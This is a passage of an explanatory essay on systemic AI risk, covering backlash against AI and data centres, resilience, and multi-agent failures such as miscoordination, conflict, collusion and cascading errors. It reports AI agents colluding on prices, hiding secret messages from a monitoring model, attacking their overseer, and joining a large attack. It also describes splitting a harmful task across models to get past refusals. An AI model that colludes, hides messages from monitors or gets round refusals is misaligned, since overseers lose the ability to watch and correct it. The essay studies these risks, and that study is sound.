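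Shared interpretations can lead to collective action. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar action in union bargaining over AI, hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data. He also expects a countermovement, because people whose jobs depend on AI companies could form a bloc to defend those companies.

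Institutions also create more possible outcomes. Early choices can become hard to reverse, as when an 1846 law settled Britain's dispute over the width of railway tracks. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. Some people may grow attached to AI companions and carers, while others may feel that AI threatens their freedom and resist it, a response psychologists call *reactance*.

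Not all of these mechanisms counteract the harm. Attachment, a pro-AI bloc and choices that are hard to reverse could make damage harder to repair. Conflict can also be a harm in itself, and the perfect storm includes riots and wars. Jedlička shows that events could unfold in many more ways than the scenarios suggest.

A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI development transforms the world. In the most dramatic branch, which he calls a *social singularity*, people cause an upheaval because they expect this threshold to arrive, and the upheaval is strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. It could even prevent the technological singularity, in which case the prediction of one would defeat itself.

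Jedlička doesn't promise that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he notes that a government that suppresses a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, because the fact that societies have often escaped technological traps doesn't guarantee they would escape one involving systems more intelligent than people. His mechanisms don't let us predict when backlash would succeed.

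### Slow adoption and resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to doubt that harms will build up. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if the underlying methods improve quickly, because organisations have to redesign their work around it. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners rebuilt their factories around production lines.

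They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely cited tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Slow adoption would lower the yearly harm $h$ in the model and give people more time to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to build resilience, which they define, following two legal scholars, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Their proposals include protecting the free press and labour markets, building early warning systems, and avoiding dependence on a few AI models that share the same weaknesses. In the toy model, raising the recovery rate from 0.2 to 0.25 lifts the maximum recovery to 6.25 points a year. With a yearly harm of 5.5, which previously led to collapse, the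 model would then settle near 33.

People have sometimes responded to a technology's harms or risks by restraining it. After the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. Nuclear power faced a backlash in many countries because people near the plants felt the safety risks directly, and this backlash is generally thought to have held the technology back severely.

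Their own counterexample is social media. They say market forces didn't protect users and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to show which harms a recommendation algorithm caused. Lost trust and manipulation, two of the main harms in the perfect storm, are also hard to trace to a cause. A blackout, by contrast, has a date, a location and usually an identifiable cause. So the resilience argument is strong for Kasirzadeh's trigger and much weaker for the slow damage that comes before it.

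Narayanan and Kapoor say that she relies largely on people who intend harm, such as cyberattackers, while their own concern is the current path of capitalism. They consider the risks from that path extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

Critics think they are too confident. The reply *AI is not normal technology* calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk and argues that events have already disproved some of their predictions, or soon will. Its author still thinks they are probably closer to the truth about how much the labour market will have changed by 2035. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but methods for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage, and the perfect storm depends heavily on such content.

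### The data centre backlash

The clearest recent case of people slowing AI down is American opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports, citing the tracking group Data Center Watch, that local resistance blocked or delayed 75 projects worth 130 billion dollars in the first three months of 2026. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people turned up at a room built for 80, and the council unanimously rejected a data centre less than two weeks after the plan became public.

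Governments have also restricted new data centres. In July, New York's governor paused state permits for those that draw 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium of its kind. *Five Truths About the Big Tech Backlash* (Bryce) reports that Loudoun County in Virginia, which has 233 data centres, stopped accepting new applications for a year. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) counts 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) reports a wave of campaigns to recall local officials.

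It is less clear how much of this is a backlash against AI. NEPM's *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI* (2026) describes a September University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which majorities of both Democrats and Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Their main concerns were the environment and local disruption. About 13 per cent cited distrust of AI and the people behind it, more than cited higher utility bills. In Holyoke, Massachusetts, residents stopped a small data centre that, on paper, would have had little effect on energy prices or the environment. This fits Jedlička's point that people respond to what a technology means to them. Many of the other campaigns, though, might have opposed a warehouse just as strongly.

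The effect on construction has been limited so far. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter: 45 projects worth 68 billion dollars. The two quarters come to 198 billion dollars, about 2 per cent of the 10 trillion in Davis and Olson's headline, and some of those projects are only delayed. Bryce concludes that the opposition isn't stopping the buildout, "at least, not yet". A council that refuses a data centre limits the supply of computing power but does not affect manipulation or surveillance by existing systems.

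### Prevention or delay

The model can show when a backlash would prevent a collapse and when it would only postpone it. In the society with a yearly harm of 5.5, damage has reached 39 after 20 years. If a backlash then halves the harm for five years and fades, damage falls to 30, but it rises again and reaches 100 about 14 years later than it would have without the backlash.

If the backlash lasts and grows with the damage, so that each point of damage reduces the yearly harm by 0.03, damage settles near 34 and the society no longer collapses. Even a response one third as strong is just enough to hold damage at 50, although a shock of more than 5 points would then cause a collapse. A weak but permanent response can therefore prevent a collapse that a stronger, temporary one would only delay.

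By this test, Loudoun County's one-year halt is a delay, unless officials use the year to write better rules. A bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades is closer to a permanent response, because a project that burdens the grid more would pay more. A committee of the House of Representatives approved the bill 52 to 0 in July, but that is an early step towards a law.

Even a permanent response depends on institutions that the accumulating harms could weaken. The residents of New Brunswick needed to find out about the plan, gather without fear, and have a council that depended on their votes. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation, surveillance and economic dependence remove these conditions one by one. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest early, while people can still organise. The backlash of 2026 is good evidence that society would not drift into collapse without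 reacting, but nobody has yet shown that such a backlash can slow the harms that are hardest to trace to a cause.

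## How do groups of agents fail when each agent works as intended?

Harm is hardest to trace when an investigator can inspect every system involved and find no fault. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes how groups of AI agents can cause such harm. It leaves out risks that a single AI system could pose in much the same way, such as ordinary misalignment. Not all of its 44 co-authors endorse every claim in it.

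They sort failures by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal.

| Failure | Do people want the agents to cooperate? | The agents' goals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Yes | The same | Two cars that both want to let an ambulance past |
| Conflict | Yes | Partly different | Assistants that compete for restaurant tables |
| Collusion | No | Usually partly different | Rival sellers that keep prices high |

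### Agents that want the same thing

Two driverless cars are side by side on a two-lane road when an ambulance comes up behind them. Both have instructions to let it through. The car on the left learned to drive in the United States, where drivers pull over to the right. The car on the right learned in India, where drivers pull over to the left. Each car does what would be right in the country where it learned to drive, so they move towards each other and block the ambulance.

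*Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same objective fail to act in a way that achieves it. Agents have the same objective only if they agree on which outcomes are better. Two agents that both want the last concert ticket don't, because only one can have it.

Hammond and colleagues tested the ambulance case. One AI model described pictures of traffic scenes, and two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 decided what the cars should do. Ordinary copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one copy on American conventions and the other on Indian ones, and the pair failed in 31 of 40. Since the training created the clash, the second figure doesn't measure how often real fleets would disagree. But the result shows that testing each model separately, in its own country, could miss the problem.

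Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from a shared result. Suppose two warehouse robots are rewarded for the warehouse's total output. One finds a quicker route on the same day that the other starts parking in a busy aisle. Output rises, so both robots learn to repeat what they did. Researchers call the problem of working out whose action caused a result *credit assignment*.

Miscoordination should become rarer as agents improve. Agents that share a goal and can talk have no reason to lie to each other, so one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. The remaining danger is in split-second decisions and in situations where the agents don't realise they need to agree on something. Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict and collusion. These come from the agents' goals, so agents that are better at pursuing their goals could make both worse.

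### Agents whose goals partly differ

Suppose a town has 5 restaurants with 20 tables each, and 80 couples want to eat out on Saturday, so there is room for everyone. Each couple has an AI assistant with instructions to keep their options open. The first 20 assistants each reserve a table at every restaurant, which takes all 100 tables. At seven o'clock, these 20 couples each pick a restaurant and cancel their other four bookings. By then the other 60 couples have made dinner at home, and 80 tables stay empty.

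Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* for any outcome like this one, where the agents' goals overlap only in part and someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. The 60 couples could have used the empty tables without making the 20 who went out worse off. Economists say such an outcome lies off the *Pareto frontier*. Conflict in this sense covers lawsuits, wars (including the flash wars in Critch's stories), and the case of the two freight firms that both dropped their check-ins and ended up poorer.

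Shared resources are a common source of conflict. GovSim, a test that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, puts language models in charge of a fishing lake, a common pasture or a set of polluting factories. A simplified lake shows how little greed it takes to ruin one. Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month for ever. Now one of them takes 12 and nobody reacts:

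| Month | Fish at the start (tonnes) | Total catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | 96 | 52 | 44 |
| 3 | 88 | 52 | 36 |
| 4 | 72 | 52 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the agents share the last catch in proportion to what each tried to take, the greedy agent ends up with about 57 tonnes and the others with about 48. If all of them had shown restraint, each would have had 120 after a year. The greedy agent, which took 12, was better off than the others throughout, so an owner who compared them would have thought it was doing well.

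In the real experiment, the agents do react, and often make things worse. Hammond and colleagues report that when one agent starts taking too much, others tend to take more. Piatti's team tested 15 models, and even the best sustained the resource in only 54 per cent of cases. Agents did better when they could talk to one another, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 54 per cent figure does not estimate how well the agents that firms use today would do.

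Agents might avoid some conflicts if they run on the same model. An agent that knows its opponent shares its model could reason that the opponent will probably make the same choice, so if it holds back, the other will too. Some philosophers and decision theorists defend this reasoning, and others reject it because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. AI systems could also mediate disputes or monitor agreements, but the competitive pressure that causes a conflict also gives each side a reason to use AI to win it.

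### Cooperation that nobody asked for

*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Customers are better off when sellers compete, but pricing software can undermine that competition without anyone intending it.

Imagine two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road. Drivers buy 1,000 litres a day, always from the cheaper station, and split evenly if the prices match. Both stations pay £1.50 a litre for fuel and sell it at £1.60, so each makes £50 a day. If both charged £1.70, each would make £100. But if one then cut its price to £1.69, it would sell all 1,000 litres and make £190.

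Now both owners hand over pricing to software, with instructions to maximise profit over the long run. Suppose each program has learned to respond to a price cut by dropping to £1.60 for $T$ days before returning to £1.70. A station that cuts its price gains £90 a day until the other reacts, which takes $t$ days, and then loses £50 a day. Cutting the price doesn't pay if

$$90\,t < 50\,T.$$

The price war has to last more than 1.8 days to deter a cut if the other station checks prices once a day, but just over 18 minutes is enough if its software reacts within ten minutes. Fast monitoring therefore makes high prices easier to sustain. Together, drivers pay an extra £100 a day, although the programs never exchanged a message and each did what its owner asked.

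Software can learn this behaviour by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, couldn't communicate, and learned only from the profits that followed each price. They settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other punished it with a price war, after which prices climbed back up. The programs needed so many practice rounds that it seemed unlikely they could learn this in a real shop.

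Language models don't need that practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on language models set prices. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions, which an owner might think harmless, substantially changed how high prices went. The researchers also found signs that the agents kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

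Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents that sold several goods split the goods between them instead of competing for each one. The paper argues that each agent in such a case succeeds at its own goal, which leaves out everyone else's welfare. Existing competition law may not catch this kind of collusion, because it often depends on finding an agreement between firms, and here there may be none.

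Where agents are allowed to talk, overseers could read their messages, but the agents might hide some of the content. Motwani and colleagues (2024) asked one language model to send a secret message to another inside ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. Success without detection rose from one generation to the next, from none for GPT-2 to 18 per cent of attempts for GPT-3.5 and 26 per cent for GPT-4. The models did this on request, so the experiment measures their ability to hide messages, not how likely they are to do so unprompted.

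### Seven things that make failure more likely

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion largely regardless of the agents' goals. They say the list is incomplete and its entries overlap.

| Risk factor | What it means | A case they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent learned to mislead a simulated market |
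| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves | False claims and bias spread as AI agents passed on information |
| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of buyers, favours agents that behave badly | Cooperation failed to develop over generations of some language-model agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | The 2010 flash crash |
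| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't take back | Systems that retaliate automatically after an attack |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | A combination of safe models did something that each would have refused or failed to do |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new ways to attack them | Agents attacked the AI system that was overseeing them, without instructions to do so |

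Hidden information can defeat a sale that both sides would welcome. Suppose a seller's agent has a machine worth £40 to its owner. It knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100, and it can name one price, $p$. Its expected profit is

$$(p - 40)\times\frac{100 - p}{100},$$

which is highest at $p = 70$. The buyer accepts 30 per cent of the time. But both sides would gain from a deal whenever the buyer's limit is above £40, which is 60 per cent of the time. The agent has chosen the best price for its owner, and half of the worthwhile deals fall through. A cleverer seller can't fix this by asking the buyer's agent for its true limit, because the buyer's agent has a reason to understate it.

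Feedback loops can also start between very simple programs. Hammond and colleagues mention two pricing bots on Amazon that offered a biology textbook for 24 million dollars in 2011. Suppose one bot always charges 99.8 per cent of the other's price, in order to be the cheapest. The other charges 127 per cent of the first one's price, perhaps because it has no copy and would have to buy one. Each round multiplies both prices by

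$$0.998 \times 1.27 \approx 1.267.$$

Two sellers' pricing rules, each responding to the other's price, raise a book from 100 dollars to more than 24 million in 53 rounds. Both rules are sensible when the other seller is a person who notices an absurd price. Nobody bought the book, so no one was hurt, but a similar loop could do damage in a market where other programs buy automatically.

The factors can also reinforce one another. Two countries' negotiating agents might get into a dispute because neither knows what the other would accept. Their responses to each other then escalate it, and they can't end it because neither trusts the other's promises. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make networks larger, faster and more densely connected, since people can copy software agents at will and a general-purpose agent can interact with almost any other. That leaves less time to intervene between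 one failure and the next.

### When other agents control the measure

In the police example, one organisation spoiled its own measure by optimising for it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (David Manheim, 2019) looks at what happens when several parties optimise at once. One party's actions can make a measure stop working for another, whether or not the first party meant to interfere.

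Manheim started from poker-playing programs. A good hand wins little if the opponent can tell you have it, so a player who understands how the opponent thinks can take advantage. Manheim identified five ways such interactions can go wrong. The examples here are invented, and all involve AI agents that book hotels for travellers.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several systems together change the situation in a way that at least one of them didn't expect | Every agent learns that late discounts mean a quiet hotel, and the discounted hotels fill up |
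| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals are compatible | Two agents for the same wedding each book a block of rooms, in different towns |
| Adversarial misalignment | One agent finds the cases that another judges badly and steers towards them | A hotel learns that booking agents ignore very short reviews, and encourages unhappy guests to be brief |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent feeds another false information or holds back true information | A hotel posts fake reviews, or pays for the removal of bad ones |
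| Goal co-option or direct hacking | One agent gains control of the system that another runs on or relies on | A hotel group buys the review site and changes how it ranks hotels |

The first two happen by accident. The others require an agent that gains from another's mistakes, and such an agent may still be doing exactly what its owner wants. Manheim's list overlaps with Hammond's classification, but Hammond and colleagues think over-optimised measures explain only some of the risk factors. The restaurant example doesn't fit well, for instance, because no measure breaks down in it. Each assistant either gets what it was after or finds the tables gone.

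Simulated financial markets provide some evidence. Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained a trading agent to maximise its profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other traders relied on. Wang and Wellman (2020) studied *spoofing*, placing orders to mislead others about demand. They found that a spoofing program could adapt to evade better and better detectors, but misled the market less each time, much as the odd spellings that get a spam email past a filter also make it less convincing. An imperfect defence can therefore still limit the damage.

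### Many limited agents, one general ability?

The groups in the examples so far do worse than their members could, but a group can also do more. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a *patchwork*. In this scenario, no single system has human-level ability in every area, but many specialised agents together do, because they can use tools, hire one another and trade skills over shared infrastructure.

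Suppose a company asks an agent to find a new use for a waste chemical. The agent pays one specialist to search patents, another to run simulations and a third to order laboratory tests. Each specialist passes its safety checks, because none could do the whole job. If the result is dangerous, perhaps no developer tested for it and no one is obviously to blame. Pierucci and colleagues, who build on this work, add that the agents in such a market could collude or fail to coordinate, so the combined system might be both powerful and unreliable.

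The idea resembles Drexler's expanding range of separate services, which he thought would be safer than one powerful agent. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a developer who tests such services separately won't notice what they can do together.

The best direct evidence concerns misuse. Jones and colleagues (2024) showed that a person can break a harmful task into parts, give the difficult but harmless parts to a capable model that would refuse the whole task, and give the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that won't refuse. The combination can succeed where either model alone would fail, so testing models one at a time can miss a dangerous ability. But a person did the planning, so the result doesn't show that agents would organise themselves. METR's finding that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face comes closer to showing this, although it doesn't show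 that the group had become generally capable.

Long chains of agents also have a reliability problem. If each handover between agents goes right 95 per cent of the time, a job with 20 handovers succeeds

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

of the time. If checks catch and repair nine out of ten errors, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. A patchwork therefore needs good quality control as well as many skills, and someone has to pay for it. Companies may find it simpler to give the whole job to one general-purpose model. Today's narrow agents already run on such models, so a world of specialists that have to trade in order to be capable is only one possibility. A patchwork is more likely if firms restrict what each agent may do, since the agents would then need one another for permissions even if they didn't need one another for skill.

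### What the experts said

Few direct measurements of these risks exist, so *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer separately and anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

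The study covered 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, which the researchers defined as those arising from agents' incentives or from the structure of the system they form, such as conflict, collusion and cascading failures. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took sensible and affordable ones.

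On average, experts gave each of the 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with sensible measures in place. Multi-agent risks were not among the five that experts rated most severe on average, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They were also not among the five that experts most often listed in their top three concerns.

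This ranking depends heavily on how the researchers divided up the risks. *Competitive dynamics*, a race to deploy AI that leads developers to release unsafe systems, came second, with a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody took further action. One expert described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If that is right, some of the danger they add would appear in the scores for cyberattacks or loss of human control. Another expert worried that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

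These percentages are uncertain. Only 109 of the 272 experts said they knew about multi-agent risks, so at most 109 rated how severe those risks are. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records. A loss of 100 billion dollars is also far smaller than the permanent collapse Kasirzadeh has in mind, so the 5 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

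### From toy markets to real ones

Hammond and colleagues say that most research on AI collusion is either speculative or confined to simple settings. The simulated markets have a few sellers and no new competitors to undercut them, customer boycotts or regulators. The lake in GovSim has no owner or police. Elinor Ostrom documented real communities that managed fisheries and pastures for generations by making and enforcing their own rules. The experiments show what agents may do when nobody has made any rules, so they are more relevant to new online markets than to a well-run fishery.

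The results also depend on the details of the simulation. Fish and colleagues found that a few words in an agent's instructions could affect prices, and Hammond and colleagues cite work by Cartea and colleagues (2022) in which sellers found it harder to collude when they could choose only from widely spaced prices. The size of an effect in one simulation is therefore a poor guide to its size elsewhere. It is safer to generalize the direction of an effect, for example that quick reactions to a rival's price cut make it easier to keep prices high.

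Petrol stations offer a rare test of this in a real market. German stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that margins rose by 9 per cent at stations with competitors nearby, and by 28 per cent in places with exactly two stations. In the two-station markets, margins rose only when both stations had switched. They found no such rise at stations without a local competitor, which should also have gained if the software had simply been better at predicting demand. The pattern fits the simulated markets closely, but the researchers had to infer from pricing behaviour which stations had adopted the software, and the stations chose whether to adopt it.

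That study covers only petrol, which is the same everywhere and has prices that every competitor can see. Wieting and Sapi (2021) also found signs of collusion between algorithms on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands, but both studies concern programs that only set prices. Most goods and services are harder to compare than petrol, so sellers have more trouble noticing and punishing a price cut. Language-model agents may overcome some of that difficulty, since they can read a competitor's advertisements and terms as well as its prices.

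Small experiments could also miss dangers that appear only at scale. A simulated lake with five agents can't show what happens when a million assistants move their users' savings to a better account on the same afternoon, a possibility Hammond and colleagues raise. They call for larger simulations and for studies that compare the results with what deployed agents do. For pricing, that would mean repeating the German comparison in a market where only some sellers use language-model agents. Researchers would need to know which sellers use them, but sellers rarely have to disclose this at present.

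## What does modelling agents, people and institutions as one complex system add?

A *complex system* is one whose parts affect each other so much that knowing each part separately is not enough to work out what the whole will do. The German petrol markets that Assad and colleagues studied are an example. An inspector who tested the pricing software at one station would have found it working as intended. Assad and colleagues found the higher margins by comparing whole local markets. Critch's account of competition as a control loop treats an entire economy as a complex system.

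Modelling a whole system takes more data and assumptions than testing one agent. It is worth the trouble if it finds failures or remedies that people would miss by examining agents one at a time.

### A preference that no fresh agent shows

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters. The instructions didn't mention a group, and nothing rewarded agreement beyond the pair.

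The researchers tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With all four models, the whole group came to use a single letter, and groups of up to 200 agents did so too. Any letter would have worked equally well, but groups settled on some much more often than others.

To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier encounters had no clear preference. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which could easily be chance. Yet groups of agents running each model favoured one of the two letters.

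The bias came from how agents responded to their recent encounters. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. Those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third encounter, agents were choosing M about 56 per cent of the time. More agents then had M in their records, which led them to choose it more often still. This reinforcing feedback made M the rule for the whole group.

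So each agent did have a bias, but it appeared only after certain histories, which a test of fresh agents never covers. An auditor could still find it by testing one agent in every possible state of memory. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for four models. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each of two words in each state, then used these records to simulate groups without calling the model again. The results closely matched groups of live agents. The behaviour of a group can therefore follow entirely from facts about its members, but predicting it requires collecting the right facts and working out what happens when the members interact.

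Flint and colleagues also found that groups could reverse an individual preference. Individual Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a trial with 24 agents may not show what a large deployment will do.

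Which agents meet each other can also change the result. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same records to simulate groups of up to 100,000 agents. When any agent could meet any other, groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he". When each agent could meet only four fixed neighbours, 95 per cent of the groups settled on "he". Such reversals were rare. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

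*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the models in the original experiment may just have repeated what they had learned from published research on such games. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and found that most recognised it as a coordination game and knew the best move after a success. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

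*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that all the models questioned believed they were playing against one opponent and recommended sticking to the first letter that worked. If each pair had done that, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would not have agreed. The reply is convincing on that point. The origin of the behaviour matters little to anyone who deploys agents, since those agents will have learned from much the same data, but it matters far more when researchers use language models as stand-ins for people.

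### When one error becomes many

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a group would abandon a letter it had settled on. They added agents that always played the other letter and looked for the smallest share that could convert everyone else. In earlier experiments with people, this share was about 25 per cent. For the language models it ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and which letter the group was already using.

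The share of committed agents needed to convert a group also depends on how the group is connected. In the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, a few agents had many connections and most had few. The median share needed was 3 per cent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when their positions were random, and 35 per cent when they held the least-connected positions. A security team that protects every agent equally would therefore give too little protection to the few best-connected agents.

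Errors can have a threshold too. Suppose a firm's agents work from one another's summaries. Each faulty summary reaches four other agents, and each of them accepts it with probability $a$ and produces a faulty summary of its own. One faulty summary then leads to $R = 4a$ new ones on average, and each of those leads to $R$ more. If $R$ is below 1, the average total, including the original, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

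| Chance that an agent accepts the error | New faulty outputs per faulty output | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 24% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 25% | 1 | No finite average |
| 30% | 1.2 | No finite average |

A test of one agent would show only a small difference between accepting 20 and 24 per cent of errors, but the average damage is five times as large at 24 per cent. Damage can also grow without any change in the agents. If the firm starts sending each summary to eight agents instead of four, an acceptance rate of 20 per cent gives $R = 1.6$.

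At an acceptance rate of 30 per cent, which is above the threshold, about 60 per cent of errors still stop early by themselves, while the other 40 per cent spread until they run out of agents to reach. An operator who has seen five errors stop therefore can't conclude that the sixth will. The damage-and-recovery model of a whole society had a similar threshold.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the reproduction number from epidemiology, $R$, to agents that pick up harmful behaviour from one another. According to the paper, $R$ has to be estimated for each deployment. A benchmark that measures the harm from a single step doesn't reveal it.

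Some researchers have measured how errors spread among a few agents:

- **Six agents.** Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false claim in groups of six copies of Grok 4.3. A third of the agents who received it directly from the first agent accepted it, however many connections they had. With two neighbours, the first agent therefore misled 0.67 others on average. With four it misled 1.33, and with five 1.67.
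- **Larger workflows.** Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, also planted false claims, in groups with several different structures. Their best-fitting models put the chance of accepting a claim between 37 and 92 per cent per link in each round. Agents that had accepted a claim almost never dropped it, and it ended up with 82 to 100 per cent of the agents.
- **Chains of three agents.** Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite. They studied unsupported claims that models made by themselves. A score for such claims fell from 0.422 in the first agent's answer to 0.272 in the third's, although accuracy also slipped from 0.789 to 0.769.

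One possible reason for the disagreement is that each agent in the chains of three received the original question as well as the earlier answers, so it could work the problem out again. An agent that sees only another agent's summary has less to check it against. Planted claims may also be harder to reject than models' ordinary mistakes.

The simple formula can also overstate the danger in a small group. Niu and colleagues followed 12 of their 36 tasks to the end. On average, only a third of the other agents accepted the false claim, even when every agent was connected to every other. By then every agent had heard the claim, and most had rejected it.

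Cutting connections also makes it harder for agents to catch each other's mistakes. In one of Niu and colleagues' calculations, 32 agents each give the right answer 65 per cent of the time and take a majority vote with their neighbours. Each agent needs 16 neighbours for the vote to be right 90 per cent of the time. If agents accept errors too readily, every network with enough connections to reach that accuracy also lets an error multiply.

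### Ten checkers with the same blind spot

A cascade needs contact between agents, but agents that never communicate can still fail together. Suppose a bank has ten AI systems check every payment, and each misses 10 per cent of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, all ten miss the same error with probability

$$0.1^{10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

Now suppose 5 per cent of errors are of a kind that none of the systems can detect, perhaps because all of them learned from the same examples. Each system still misses 10 per cent of errors overall, so a test of any one system gives the same result as before.

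| Number of checkers | All miss an error, if independent | All miss an error, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 5% |

With the blind spot, the second checker catches almost everything that extra checkers can catch. The other eight cost money and make people at the bank feel safer, but they barely reduce the risk. Whether the risk is one in ten billion or one in twenty depends entirely on how the checkers' mistakes are related, which nobody can learn by testing them separately.

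Real models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

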